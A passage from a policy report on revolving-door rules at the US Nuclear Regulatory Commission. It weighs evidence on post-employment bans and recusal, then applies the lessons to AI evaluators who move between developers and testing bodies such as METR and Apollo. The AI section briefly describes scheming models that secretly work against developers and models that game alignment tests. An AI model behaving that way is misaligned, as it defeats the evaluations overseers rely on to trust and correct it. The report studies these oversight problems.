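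Officials also responded to changes in their job prospects outside government. After Congress passed a major financial reform in 2010, 25 agencies had to write hundreds of new rules. Employees at those agencies became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to earn just under the threshold, presumably because expertise in the new rules was valuable to companies.

This is causal evidence that officials value the freedom to contact their old agency for a new employer. It does not show whether they do favours for that employer while still in office. The one-year ban on advising foreign governments starts at the same pay level, so some officials may have had those governments in mind as employers instead.

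### Where the NRC falls

The NRC is not among the 33 agencies, nor was it in the equivalent group in either earlier draft. It has a cluster only in one robustness check, for which Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible curve. In that check, the NRC official on the margin gave up $12,000 a year, or 10.7% of the agency's average salary. This result is weak because it appears with only one shape of curve, so the NRC probably belongs with the 133 agencies that had no clear cluster.

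That could mean that senior NRC staff care little about industry jobs, or that the ban barely limits their job prospects. A lobbyist has to contact officials to do her job, but an engineer can sell a reactor company her technical judgement without contacting the NRC. We can also learn almost nothing from the test about resident inspectors, because the standard federal pay scale stops $23,000 to $29,000 below the threshold.

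The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites, did have a cluster. It appears in the main estimate and all three robustness checks, and the official on the margin gave up $11,000 a year. Senior staff in at least one nuclear safety body seem to protect their chances of getting jobs outside government. But the board advises the Department of Energy and does not license commercial reactors, so its staff may have quite different employers in mind.

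### How much pay an official should give up

The economists' model gives a condition for the marginal official, who gains and loses equally by holding down her pay:

Δw/w = λθτ / (r − μ)

- Δw/w is the share of her salary that she gives up to stay below the threshold.
- λ is her chance of getting an outside job offer in a given year.
- θ is her outside pay relative to her government pay, adjusted for anything she would miss about public service.
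- τ is the share of her outside earnings that the ban would cost her.
- r is the yearly rate at which she discounts future income.
- μ is the yearly growth of her pay.

Suppose λ is 0.08, θ is 1.2, τ is 0.02 and r − μ is 0.05. An official earning $185,000 would then give up 0.08 × 1.2 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 3.8% of her salary (about $7,000), to avoid the ban. If the ban became twice as costly to her, τ would be 0.04 and she would give up 7.7%. A longer ban therefore gives officials a stronger reason to avoid it.

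For the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the economists set λ at 0.122, θ at 1.5, τ at 0.029 and r − μ at 0.087. With these values, the formula gives about 6%, or roughly $11,000, which matches the board's payroll. The match doesn't independently support the model, because the economists calculated θ from the same pay cut.

They also assumed that an official under the ban loses a full year of outside earnings, even though she can start the job at once and work behind the scenes. If she loses only half a year of those earnings, the outside job must be worth twice as much to her to explain the same sacrifice.

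### Do officials regulate more strictly under a ban?

Agencies with a cluster had 15% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and the public spent about 2 million fewer hours a month complying with them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as a sign of regulatory capture. But agencies with a cluster also tended to be more independent, attract more lobbying and deal with better-paid industries, and the October comparison does not adjust for any of these differences.

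The number of paperwork rules is also an odd measure of leniency. The group with clusters includes the National Gallery of Art and the US Holocaust Memorial Council, which would have little reason to regulate companies even if their staff were strict.

The SEC is a closer comparison. The economists studied enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. After the ban took effect in 2014, lawyers just above the threshold became about 35 percentage points more likely to file an enforcement action in a given year, relative to colleagues just below it in the same office. They also filed more contested cases. If these lawyers had mainly been using tough enforcement to impress future employers, the ban should have made them less active.

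But the increase was only relative. In the simplest version of the comparison, the share of unrestricted lawyers (those below the threshold) who filed an action fell by 40 percentage points after the ban took effect, while the share of restricted lawyers who did so hardly changed.

The lawyers could also influence which group they were in. The share of the sample earning just under the threshold rose from 64% before 2014 to 94% afterwards. The few who stayed above it may have been those who cared least about leaving and most about enforcement. If so, the ban changed who was in each group without changing how anyone worked.

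### What a longer ban does in the model

To simulate other policies, the economists let the official in their model choose how lenient to be. Leniency raises her future outside pay, but a watchdog may catch her. In the October version, a two-year ban reduces leniency by just 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban raises leniency by 1.7% and the supply of recruits by 0.18%. The March draft had larger but still small effects on leniency, with a 2.7% fall from a two-year ban and a 3% rise from abolition.

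The effects are small partly because officials can escape the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold. Under a two-year ban, they are willing to give up almost twice as much pay to stay below it. Giving up more pay gives them more reason to be lenient, in the hope that a future employer will make up the loss. At the SEC, the simulated two-year ban increases leniency by 0.4%.

Closer monitoring works far better in the model. If the expected penalty for leniency doubles because the official is more likely to be caught, she chooses about half as much leniency, and recruitment falls by 4.1%. Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions that outside pay rises in proportion to leniency and that the expected penalty rises with the square of leniency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues got a reduction of 38.5% in the March version, using somewhat different assumptions. Neither version estimates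 how much extra monitoring would be needed.

Another assumption in the model is that employers reward leniency. If nuclear companies instead reward skill and toughness, a longer ban would give inspectors less reason to be tough.

### What happened when lawmakers imposed bans

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) studied laws restricting the jobs that state public utility commissioners could take after leaving office. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, it found that the laws temporarily held down electricity prices for industrial customers but had no effect for households or commercial customers. If commissioners had been keeping prices high in the hope of jobs at utilities, one would expect the laws to hold down prices for more customers and for longer.

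Commissioners under these laws also served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private-sector work. This might mean that the states were attracting weaker candidates, though the trouble finding work is weak evidence of that, because the laws were meant to make some private-sector jobs harder to get.

These results don't transfer easily to nuclear safety, because electricity prices are public but there is no comparable figure for how strictly an inspector judges a doubtful weld.

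Research on legislatures suggests another limit. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the share who became lobbyists. Cain and Drutman (2014) found that after a 2007 law imposed a one-year ban on some congressional staff, fewer of those staff became lobbyists, but demand for staff not covered by the ban rose by an equivalent amount. If the NRC's office directors faced a longer ban, a nuclear company could similarly hire their deputies instead.

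### How quickly contacts lose their value

A longer ban might still help if an official's contacts became less useful while she waited. Bils and Judd (2025), in *Working for the Revolving Door*, model lobbyists whose connections lose value as their former colleagues leave government. In the payroll study, about 10% of employees left the government each year. At that rate, 90% of a former official's colleagues would still be there after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. Former NRC officials should be losing contacts faster at the moment, since the agency lost nearly a fifth of its staff between January 2025 and April 2026.

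Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after hiring officials who had left their posts within the previous two years. A one-year ban covers only half that period, which is an argument for a two-year ban, at least for officials who award contracts. An official's knowledge of current plans and priorities may go out of date sooner than her contacts do.

### Comparing the possible reforms

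For a nuclear regulator, a narrow employment ban and a public record of recusals look more promising than a longer ban on contact, although every option has an obvious way around it.

| Reform | What it would mainly block | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contact ban | Use of old contacts | Have a colleague make the call, or stay below the pay threshold |
| Employment ban | A job as the reward for leniency | Join a consultancy, or agree on a job that starts later |
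| Paid cooling-off period | Financial pressure to start work at once | Advise the future employer informally while waiting |
| Limits on behind-the-scenes work | Sale of inside knowledge | Give the advice in private conversation |
| Public recusal register | Secret job talks while in office | Postpone the talks, or use a go-between |

A longer contact ban would work better without the pay threshold. If the ban covered everyone, officials couldn't avoid it by refusing a raise, but it would also apply to junior staff with little influence. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest tightening restrictions gradually as salary rises, so that no single raise triggers all of them. Neither change would stop a company from rewarding a lenient official with a job.

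An employment ban directly targets that reward, although a company can still offer a job that starts when the ban ends. At the 10% discount rate used in the payroll study, a job worth $1 million that starts three years late is still worth about $750,000 today, before subtracting any pay the official loses while she waits.

The range of employers a ban covers matters as much as its length. Katic found that more former commissioners went first to law and consulting firms than to companies they had regulated, so a ban covering only licensees would miss a common route. A ban on working for or advising any company whose cases the official had handled, as in France, would cover most of the companies the official could have favoured, while leaving officials free to work for the rest of the industry. It would not cover indirect help like that given to Jeffrey Merrifield, whom the head of a utility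 recommended to other companies.

Paying officials during a cooling-off period makes a long employment ban fairer and gives them less reason to break it. But the payment also removes part of the deterrent. In the formula above, τ is zero if the ban costs the official nothing. She would no longer hold down her salary to avoid the ban, but the industry job would be as attractive to her as if there were no ban. Her contacts and inside knowledge would still become outdated during the waiting period.

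Limits on behind-the-scenes work would close the biggest gap in American law, but they would be hard to enforce because the only witnesses to advice given inside a company are people who benefit from it. By contrast, when a former NRC official phones the agency, at least one NRC employee knows about it.

The law could require the company to keep her away from named cases and certify that it had done so. That might work for a single licence application, but it would hardly stop her from using her general knowledge of how NRC reviewers think. Excluding her could also harm safety if she was the engineer most likely to notice a mistake in the application.

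A public recusal register would cover the period when an official still has power over the company. With such a register, anyone could have compared Merrifield's votes with his job search. It would miss an inspector who hopes for a job but hasn't spoken to anyone about one, since she would have nothing to declare.

Immediate publication might also lead some officials to resign before they start looking for work. The NRC could reduce that problem by recording each recusal at once but publishing the company's name only after the talks end or the official leaves. Researchers could then check whether officials had treated those companies differently in the months before the talks began.

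The right restriction may also depend on the new job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should vary with the agency an official leaves and the role she takes in the private sector. On that view, the NRC might impose a longer cooling-off period on a former reviewer who becomes a company's head of licensing than on one who joins its maintenance department. Officials could use vague job titles to avoid such a rule, so the rule would have to depend on the work they actually do.

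## What expertise does movement bring, and what would a stricter ban cost?

A stricter ban on industry jobs could deter some engineers from joining the NRC, but it could also keep some experienced staff from leaving. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. No one has shown that inspectors from industry do better work than those the NRC trains, although many people who know the agency well value experience running a plant.

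### What an industry recruit may know

The best argument for hiring from industry is that people who have worked there know things nobody writes down. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its staff are under pressure to finish repairs and restart it. Someone who has worked through a few refuelling shutdowns knows which jobs people rush. Suppose a maintenance log lists a check on a valve high on a wall. A career regulator may see a complete record, but a former maintenance supervisor may know that nobody can reach the valve without scaffolding, and ask whether anyone put any up that week.

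A company's engineers may also know about a danger that its regulator has not acted on. A participant at the roundtable that Bowen and Ponangi summarised said that TEPCO engineers had known before 2011 about the risk of a 16-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, but that the regulator did nothing. An engineer who had moved from TEPCO to the regulator might have urged it to act. But she would have needed managers there who were willing to impose expensive protection on the company, and the Diet's inquiry found that the companies had captured their regulators. More hires from TEPCO could just as easily have shared the company's view of the risk.

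People who have worked on both sides draw on the experience. At the NRC's staffing briefing in May 2026, the chairman, Ho Nieh, recalled being site vice president at a plant where the whole team followed the company's way of working, and asked how the NRC would achieve the same in its regional offices. Douglas Weaver compared the NRC's hiring with his experience in the private sector and said that a prompt job offer makes a big difference. They could have learned these management lessons in almost any large company, though a meeting about staffing gave them little reason to discuss technical matters. Both men also have a personal interest in the view that an industry career is good preparation for the commission.

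*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) collected more detailed testimony from former NRC officials, including five former commissioners. Some thought the agency had replaced specialists with generalists who rely on written guidance when they don't know enough themselves. One described a technical reviewer who misunderstood a system's safety design. The supposed problem reached a division director, and the agency later held a training session to explain the design.

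The officials spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell which of them now earn money from nuclear companies. The publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants more reactors built. Some of the testimony also weakens the case for hiring from industry. Lutz and Cole report that former resident inspectors have been among the NRC's most effective employees because they understand how reactors operate. Inspectors can learn this while working for the NRC, but they watch other people run the plant and never have to decide for themselves whether to delay a restart for a repair.

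### Evidence beyond testimony

The NRC does not appear to publish the share of its recruits who come from nuclear companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that the agency's workforce tracking data were incomplete and unreliable, so a share calculated from them might be inaccurate.

For resident inspectors, what the NRC calls "relevant non-NRC experience" is a rough measure of industry experience. It is rough because it includes work at naval shipyards, in the Navy's nuclear programme and at Energy Department sites as well as at commercial plants. A 2013 NRC analysis found that the median had fallen from 10.4 years to 4.0, a drop large enough to test whether industry experience is essential. If it is, inspectors should have started to miss more, but nobody seems to have checked. Inspectors' time at the NRC and at their current plants had risen moderately, which may have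 made up for some of the loss.

Recruits from industry might qualify as inspectors faster than other recruits. In a 2026 advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, the NRC said it expected a new inspector to qualify within two years. Staff can now skip 29 technical courses by passing an exam, which should help anyone who already knows the subject. But the NRC doesn't let resident inspectors count earlier experience towards two courses, on investigating the root causes of incidents and on estimating risk. There seem to be no published figures on how long recruits from different backgrounds take to qualify.

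The NRC doesn't always put plant experience first. In a 2026 USAJOBS advertisement for senior resident inspectors, it preferred applicants with significant experience carrying out its oversight process. An engineer from a power company would normally have experienced that process only as an employee of the company being inspected.

The NRC can also waste the experience it hires. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, David Lochbaum, who once taught at the NRC's training centre, recalled a student who had spent 30 years in the industry, all of them on pressurised water reactors. The NRC had assigned him to boiling water reactors, the other main American type, though Lochbaum thought he could easily have taught the course on pressurised water reactors. This is only an anecdote, but in a survey Lochbaum cited, 19% of respondents did not think the NRC properly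 considered expertise when assigning resident inspectors to sites.

Feinstein found that NRC inspectors differ in how many violations they detect, but no published study appears to compare them by background. The NRC already tracks resident inspectors' experience and reports on it every three years, so it could separate inspectors with commercial experience from those with naval experience and compare what each group finds at the same plants.

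### What a company gains from a former regulator

Before a company files an application, a former NRC reviewer can tell it what evidence the agency will want and where its safety analysis is weak. The NRC also benefits if its staff spend less time on poor applications. Researchers could test whether former reviewers improve applications, because the NRC publishes applicants' reports and its staff's comments on them. If they do, NRC staff who never worked with them should also raise fewer questions. If only their former colleagues raise fewer, influence is the more likely explanation.

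A former inspector can also join a company's internal safety review and look for faults before the NRC finds them. The American bans hardly affect this work, though the French ban would forbid it if she had supervised that company. Nobody seems to have compared the safety records of plants that employ former inspectors with those of plants that don't.

### What the NRC has lost

GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) that the NRC had lost about 500 staff, net of new recruits, between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of those who left retired voluntarily. NRC officials and most of the other people GAO interviewed said that competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years.

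Job titles give some idea of which skills the NRC lost. NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, the agency's answers to a Senate committee in August 2025, lists the posts of 112 employees who had accepted the government's offer of paid leave before resigning. Eight were resident or senior resident inspectors, six of them senior resident inspectors in one region. Others specialised in groundwater, soil and rock engineering, or risk analysis. The agency had hired 56 people since January, none with the title of resident inspector, though some of the engineers among them may become resident inspectors later. The list doesn't show how many of the 112 went to work for the industry.

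The NRC does not know exactly what staff it needs. It told the Senate committee that it had no set number of posts to fill after the resignations. A year later, GAO found that the NRC still had not finished a planning tool for recording its employees' skills and forecasting critical needs. After several delays, the agency planned to finish the tool in the last three months of 2026. Until then, the NRC will find it hard to say which specialists a stricter ban would be most likely to drive away.

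The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to compete for staff by hiring people directly, paying them more flexibly, and awarding bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000, or about $18,600 each. It had told the Senate of 27 direct hires, but presumably made those under an older power. NRC officials blamed the limited use of the new powers on a reorganisation and unfinished planning work. Former officials told Lutz and Cole that many strong candidates turn the agency down for better-paid industry jobs. An employee who stays in one grade takes 18 years to climb its ten pay steps. Higher pay, which the NRC has barely tried, could offset some of the harm a stricter ban would do.

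Part of the shortage is a political choice. FedScoop reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut the NRC by another 196 full-time employees, or 7%. Commissioner Bradley Crowell called the staffing situation "unsustainable".

### How many recruits a ban could cost

The NRC's chief human capital officer expects annual losses to return to about 7% of staff, which would mean replacing about 170 of the agency's 2,400 people each year. In the payroll simulation, a two-year ban on contact reduced the supply of recruits by 0.13%. At the NRC, that would mean one fewer recruit every four or five years. An employment ban would surely deter more people, because it would rule out jobs rather than just restrict contact.

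But an employment ban would also lead some people to stay at the NRC, though nobody knows how many. Suppose a fifth of those 170 leavers, or 34, would have gone to companies covered by the ban, and half of them stay for good instead. The NRC then needs 17 fewer recruits a year, so the ban leaves it short only if recruitment falls by more than 10%. If only a tenth would have gone to those companies and a quarter of them stay, a fall of more than 2.5% would leave it short.

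A stricter ban could affect the quality of a regulator's staff as well as their number. The people who stay would have more experience than the recruits who never apply, but some may stay only because they can't take the job they want. A mid-career engineer at a power company may also be unusually hard to recruit, because she would give up the right to return to the work she knows best.

### When the revolving door is more useful

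Asaf Eckstein, a law professor, and two students studied 6,430 directors and senior executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest American listed companies. They found that 495, or 7.7%, had worked in government before taking their current jobs, and that 298 of the companies had at least one such person. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that the value of such moves depends on the agency, the official's seniority, the sector, the new job and the time between the two posts.

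They counted moves and reviewed other scholars' views on those moves, but did not measure how well former officials performed. Their sample also covers only top positions at very large listed companies. It would include a former NRC chairman on Southern Company's board, but not an inspector who becomes a maintenance engineer or a lawyer who joins a private reactor developer.

Their criteria are still useful for nuclear regulation, although they can conflict. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector. An NRC engineer who joins a reactor company stays in the same sector, so her knowledge is more useful there, but she is also more likely to have ruled on her new employer's business. Seniority is a better guide, because a commissioner's contacts and influence may be worth more to a company than her engineering, while a junior specialist has little to offer except her skill.

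A former official's new job matters at least as much. Eckstein and the students found a significant number of former officials working as chief legal or compliance officers, jobs that other researchers often overlook. At a nuclear company, a former inspector who checks safety work probably does more for the public than one who negotiates with the NRC over licences.

Time reduces both the danger and the benefit, because contacts and knowledge go out of date. More than a third of the former officials had joined their companies within two years of leaving government. An engineer who left a plant for the regulator ten years ago still understands shutdowns but may not know the plant's current equipment or managers.

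### Other sources of expertise

No single alternative to hiring from industry supplies all the same knowledge. National laboratories have reactor scientists, but a participant in the roundtable summarised by Bowen and Ponangi pointed out that Idaho National Laboratory is a research centre and lacks the operating experience of the industry's own safety body. The participant was criticising start-ups that go there for advice, but a regulator that relied on the laboratory would also miss that experience.

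The Navy and its shipyards are closer to daily operations. Lutz and Cole recommend recruiting from them and from maritime academies, whose graduates are used to working with heavy machinery under strict discipline. These recruits would not have worked for a licensee, but they would still need to learn how a commercial plant works, and power companies also want to hire them.

Universities can supply specialists in subjects such as earthquakes and materials, and most of Japan's current commissioners spent their careers in universities or public research. However, academics usually lack practical experience. Some countries also have technical support organisations, which analyse safety questions for the regulator, as France's institute did before the merger. These organisations can keep specialists for decades, but someone who can check a calculation may not know how a tired crew will follow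 a procedure.

The NRC's own apprenticeship is the most direct substitute, but it is small. Its first three classes, which started in 2020, 2022 and 2024, produced 71 graduates. Even the class of 30 planned for 2026 would fill fewer than one in five of a normal year's vacancies. Former officials praised its practical training but said budget cuts since the mid-2000s had reduced plant visits and simulator sessions for staff generally. When Weaver asked how many graduates stay at the agency, managers promised to send him the figures later.

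Some skills can also come from outside the nuclear industry. Brody reported in *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency’s Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* that the NRC had trouble staffing its team of cybersecurity inspectors. A computer security specialist could leave the NRC to work for a bank, so a ban on later jobs in the nuclear industry would probably worry her less than it would a reactor engineer.

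### Which restrictions would cost expertise

The table gives likely costs, inferred from how each rule works.

| Restriction | Likely cost to the regulator | Likely cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing earlier ties to plant staff | Almost none | None |
| Recusal from a former employer's cases | Recruits can't use their knowledge where it is freshest | None |
| Ban on contact after leaving | Very small | Small, since a colleague can make the call |
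| Ban on advice about cases the official handled | Small | Loses help with safety as well as with lobbying |
| Ban on joining companies whose cases the official handled | Small for resident inspectors, large for some specialists | Loses the people who know its plants best |
| Ban on joining any nuclear company | Probably the largest loss of recruits | Loses all recent NRC staff |
| Ban on hiring recent industry employees | Loses current knowledge of plants | None, and it may keep more of its staff |

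According to the NRC (2022), its resident inspectors already have to tell their managers about any earlier relationship with a plant's staff or contractors. A manager can then send someone else, and the agency can still use the inspector's knowledge at other plants.

A ban on joining companies whose cases an official had handled would affect some officials much more than others. A resident inspector at one plant would lose one possible employer. An earthquake specialist at headquarters might review applications from almost every power company, so the same rule could exclude her from most of the industry. Such specialists may be the hardest to replace. The NRC could limit the ban to cases in which the official made or signed the decision, but companies could then still reward a specialist with a job when her advice had settled the case.

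Cutting back talks between regulator and industry carries a different risk. Kazuto Suzuki, in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, argues that Japan's new regulator became isolated from the power companies in its effort to be independent. In his view, companies now meet its demands like pupils doing homework and have little reason to look for further improvements. Shunichi Tanaka, the regulator's first chairman, told the investigators that he had wanted all talks with companies to be public because private ones would arouse suspicion. The isolation Suzuki describes is weak evidence against employment bans, because it came from how the two sides talked, not from rules about jobs, and the regulator has taken staff on loan from companies.

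The timing of a new ban could matter as much as its scope. According to Lutz and Cole, nearly a third of NRC staff are already eligible to retire. If Congress announced an employment ban a year in advance, many of them could leave for industry before it took effect. Exempting current employees would prevent that rush, but the ban would then take many years to cover most of the agency.

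## What carries over to AI evaluators who come from AI developers?

AI evaluators test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. The companies that build those models want to hire these evaluators. The NRC's rules on recusal and investments would transfer well to this field, but its bans on former officials would not cover most private evaluators and might outlast the models the evaluators had tested.

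### Who tests frontier models

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both governments announced these bodies as AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025.

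Private organisations do much of the other testing. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office under contract. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions.

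### People who have changed sides

Paul Christiano has moved from industry to government and back. He led alignment work at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US institute (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The board seat evidently hasn't stopped him from criticising the company, but we can't infer from this how he judged it while he was in government.

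Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK institute, where he became chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, moved to Anthropic in 2025.

American law allowed Kelly to take the job. In August 2024, while she was director, the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. An agreement with a named company looks like a particular matter involving specific parties. If she took part personally and substantially in the Anthropic agreement, the lifetime ban would stop her from representing the company to the government about it, but would not stop her from advising her new colleagues.

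Three well-known careers can't show how often evaluators move. As with the NRC, that would take a full count of leavers.

### The conflict rules that apply now

The rules for government evaluators depend on who employs them. CAISI's employees are federal employees, so they face the same contact bans and recusal law as NRC staff. The UK institute's civil servants come under Britain's business appointment rules, which would require almost anyone to apply for permission before joining a company whose models they had recently tested.

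The EU has a scientific panel of experts who advise on general-purpose models and can alert the AI Office to dangerous ones. Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any AI provider and to declare their interests publicly. It also requires the AI Office to set up procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

Private evaluators write their own rules. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

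Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it explains that it generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a normal, properly paid industry. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any other grant or investment from a company it tests or expects to test. It also removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the company. Apollo's published details do not mention job offers or cooling-off periods.

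Each arrangement leaves the organisation with a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Apollo may want the next contract, while METR needs access to the next model. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

### How the two fields compare

| Point | Nuclear safety in the United States | Frontier AI |
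|---|---|---|
| Possible employers | Plant owners, vendors, consultancies and laboratories | Few frontier developers, but many other technology companies |
| Pay | The NRC follows a federal pay scale and loses people to better-paid jobs | Some private evaluators match developers' base salaries, but developers add shares |
| Shares | Many NRC staff may not own shares in the industry | People who come from developers may own a lot of them |
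| Speed of change | A reactor runs for decades | A new model may replace the old one within months |
| Legal power | The NRC can refuse a licence or close a plant | Private evaluators have none, and the UK and US institutes test mostly by agreement |
| Who pays | Mainly licensees, through compulsory fees | Donors, taxpayers or the developer |

A machine-learning engineer has more places to work than a reactor engineer, so annoying one developer is less of a risk to her career. The difference is smaller if she wants to stay in frontier safety research. There are so few frontier developers that she might also test models from most of them within two or three years. A French-style ban on joining any company she had assessed would then shut her out of most of the field, just as it would shut out an earthquake specialist at the NRC.

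The gap in base pay may be small at the best-funded evaluators. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Barnes said METR competes directly with developers for staff and called the pay developers offer "skyrocketing". Government bodies tied to civil-service pay scales can't match these salaries. Patent examiners favoured likely employers more when those employers were hiring heavily. If AI evaluators behave the same way, relying on their self-restraint is especially risky during the present hiring boom.

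Paying employees in shares makes the problem worse. Developers often give employees part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone who resigns usually keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. If a developer lent an employee to an evaluator and let her shares keep vesting, she would be gaining more shares in the company while she tested its models.

Because AI changes quickly, some nuclear rules would be weaker for AI evaluators and others stronger. The lifetime ban lasts only as long as the case, and an evaluation may be over, and the model obsolete, before the evaluator changes jobs. But by the end of a one-year cooling-off period, most of the secrets she could sell might be out of date. The wait would also be harder on her than on a reactor engineer, whose knowledge of pumps and valves will still be useful a year later.

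It is also harder to tell whether an AI evaluator has been lenient. An NRC inspector compares a plant with written requirements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that AI has no equivalent and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. A lenient evaluator could therefore pass off a favour as a reasonable judgement. This lack of settled methods also strengthens the case for hiring from developers, since someone who has trained these models may be better at noticing when one has learned to game a test.

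Licensees also fund nuclear regulators, but unlike an AI developer paying an evaluator, a reactor owner can't choose a different regulator or cancel the inspection.

### What a contract could copy

The federal post-employment bans don't cover employees of METR or Apollo unless they used to work for the government, and the federal recusal law doesn't cover them either. Evaluators could write similar rules into their employment contracts, and some of those rules would work better if developers also agreed to them.

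| Rule for officials | Version for a private evaluator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One-year recusal from a former employer's cases | No testing of a former employer's models for a year | She may know those models best |
| Ban on shares in listed nuclear companies | No shares in any frontier developer, and recusal until she sells | Unlisted shares can be hard to sell |
| Recusal while seeking a job | Written notice of any approach, then a handover | Few colleagues may know the model |
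| Ban on contact about cases she handled | No part in her new employer's dealings with the evaluator over models she tested | The developer has to cooperate |
| Ban on taking the job, as in France | Promise not to join a company she has tested | Courts may refuse to enforce it |

A fixed deadline for selling shares, like the NRC's 90 days, could exclude good recruits, because an evaluator who owns shares in an unlisted developer may have to wait until the company allows a sale. A more practical rule would let her keep the shares for a while but bar her from working on anything that affected them.

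An employment ban is the hardest rule to copy. California, where METR and several of the main developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a lawful job, so legislators would probably have to impose such a ban.

Contracts are also weaker than criminal law. An employee of an evaluator who hides job talks with a developer can be fired, but that penalty can't deter her once she has left. A developer has more to lose if it has promised to report any approach it makes to an evaluator's staff, because the evaluator could make a breach public.

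### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest equivalent to a resident inspector is an evaluator who works inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside teams ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

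Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should not own equity in the company they evaluate. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and office space. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. A redaction could still remove the evidence that readers need to judge a conclusion.

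On paper, this is close to what a resident inspector gets. NRC regulations require a plant's owner to provide rent-free office space and access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. But the owner can't withdraw that access if it dislikes the inspector's report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for the state.

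Gyges' objection is right about legal power, but it doesn't show that METR will be lenient. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, so outsiders will be able to see how critical it is of Anthropic, but not whether it would have been more critical if Anthropic couldn't end the arrangement.

Congress could make outside evaluation compulsory. In November three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and impose civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One of the three, Celeste Maloy, said the bill would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work, but did not say who would employ them. If they were federal employees, the existing contact bans and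 recusal law would cover them from their first day.

Anthropic's draft bill would rely on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Politico's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk of one of the disasters the bill lists. The federal bans would not cover these evaluators unless the bill extended them. The payment condition would also leave evaluators under pressure to please the developer, who could pay the full fee for a critical report and hire somebody else next time.

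Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. It is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### Resident-inspector safeguards in an AI company

The NRC limits an inspector's total time at one plant to ten years. That limit would be too long to matter at an AI company. Anthropic, for example, has not existed for ten years. A limit of one or two years would make more sense, although a new evaluator might need months to understand the company's internal systems.

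Frequent rotation also requires many evaluators. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Placing six people in each of the five companies that METR has worked with would take 30 people. More people could train as evaluators, but in the short run many recruits would come from the developers.

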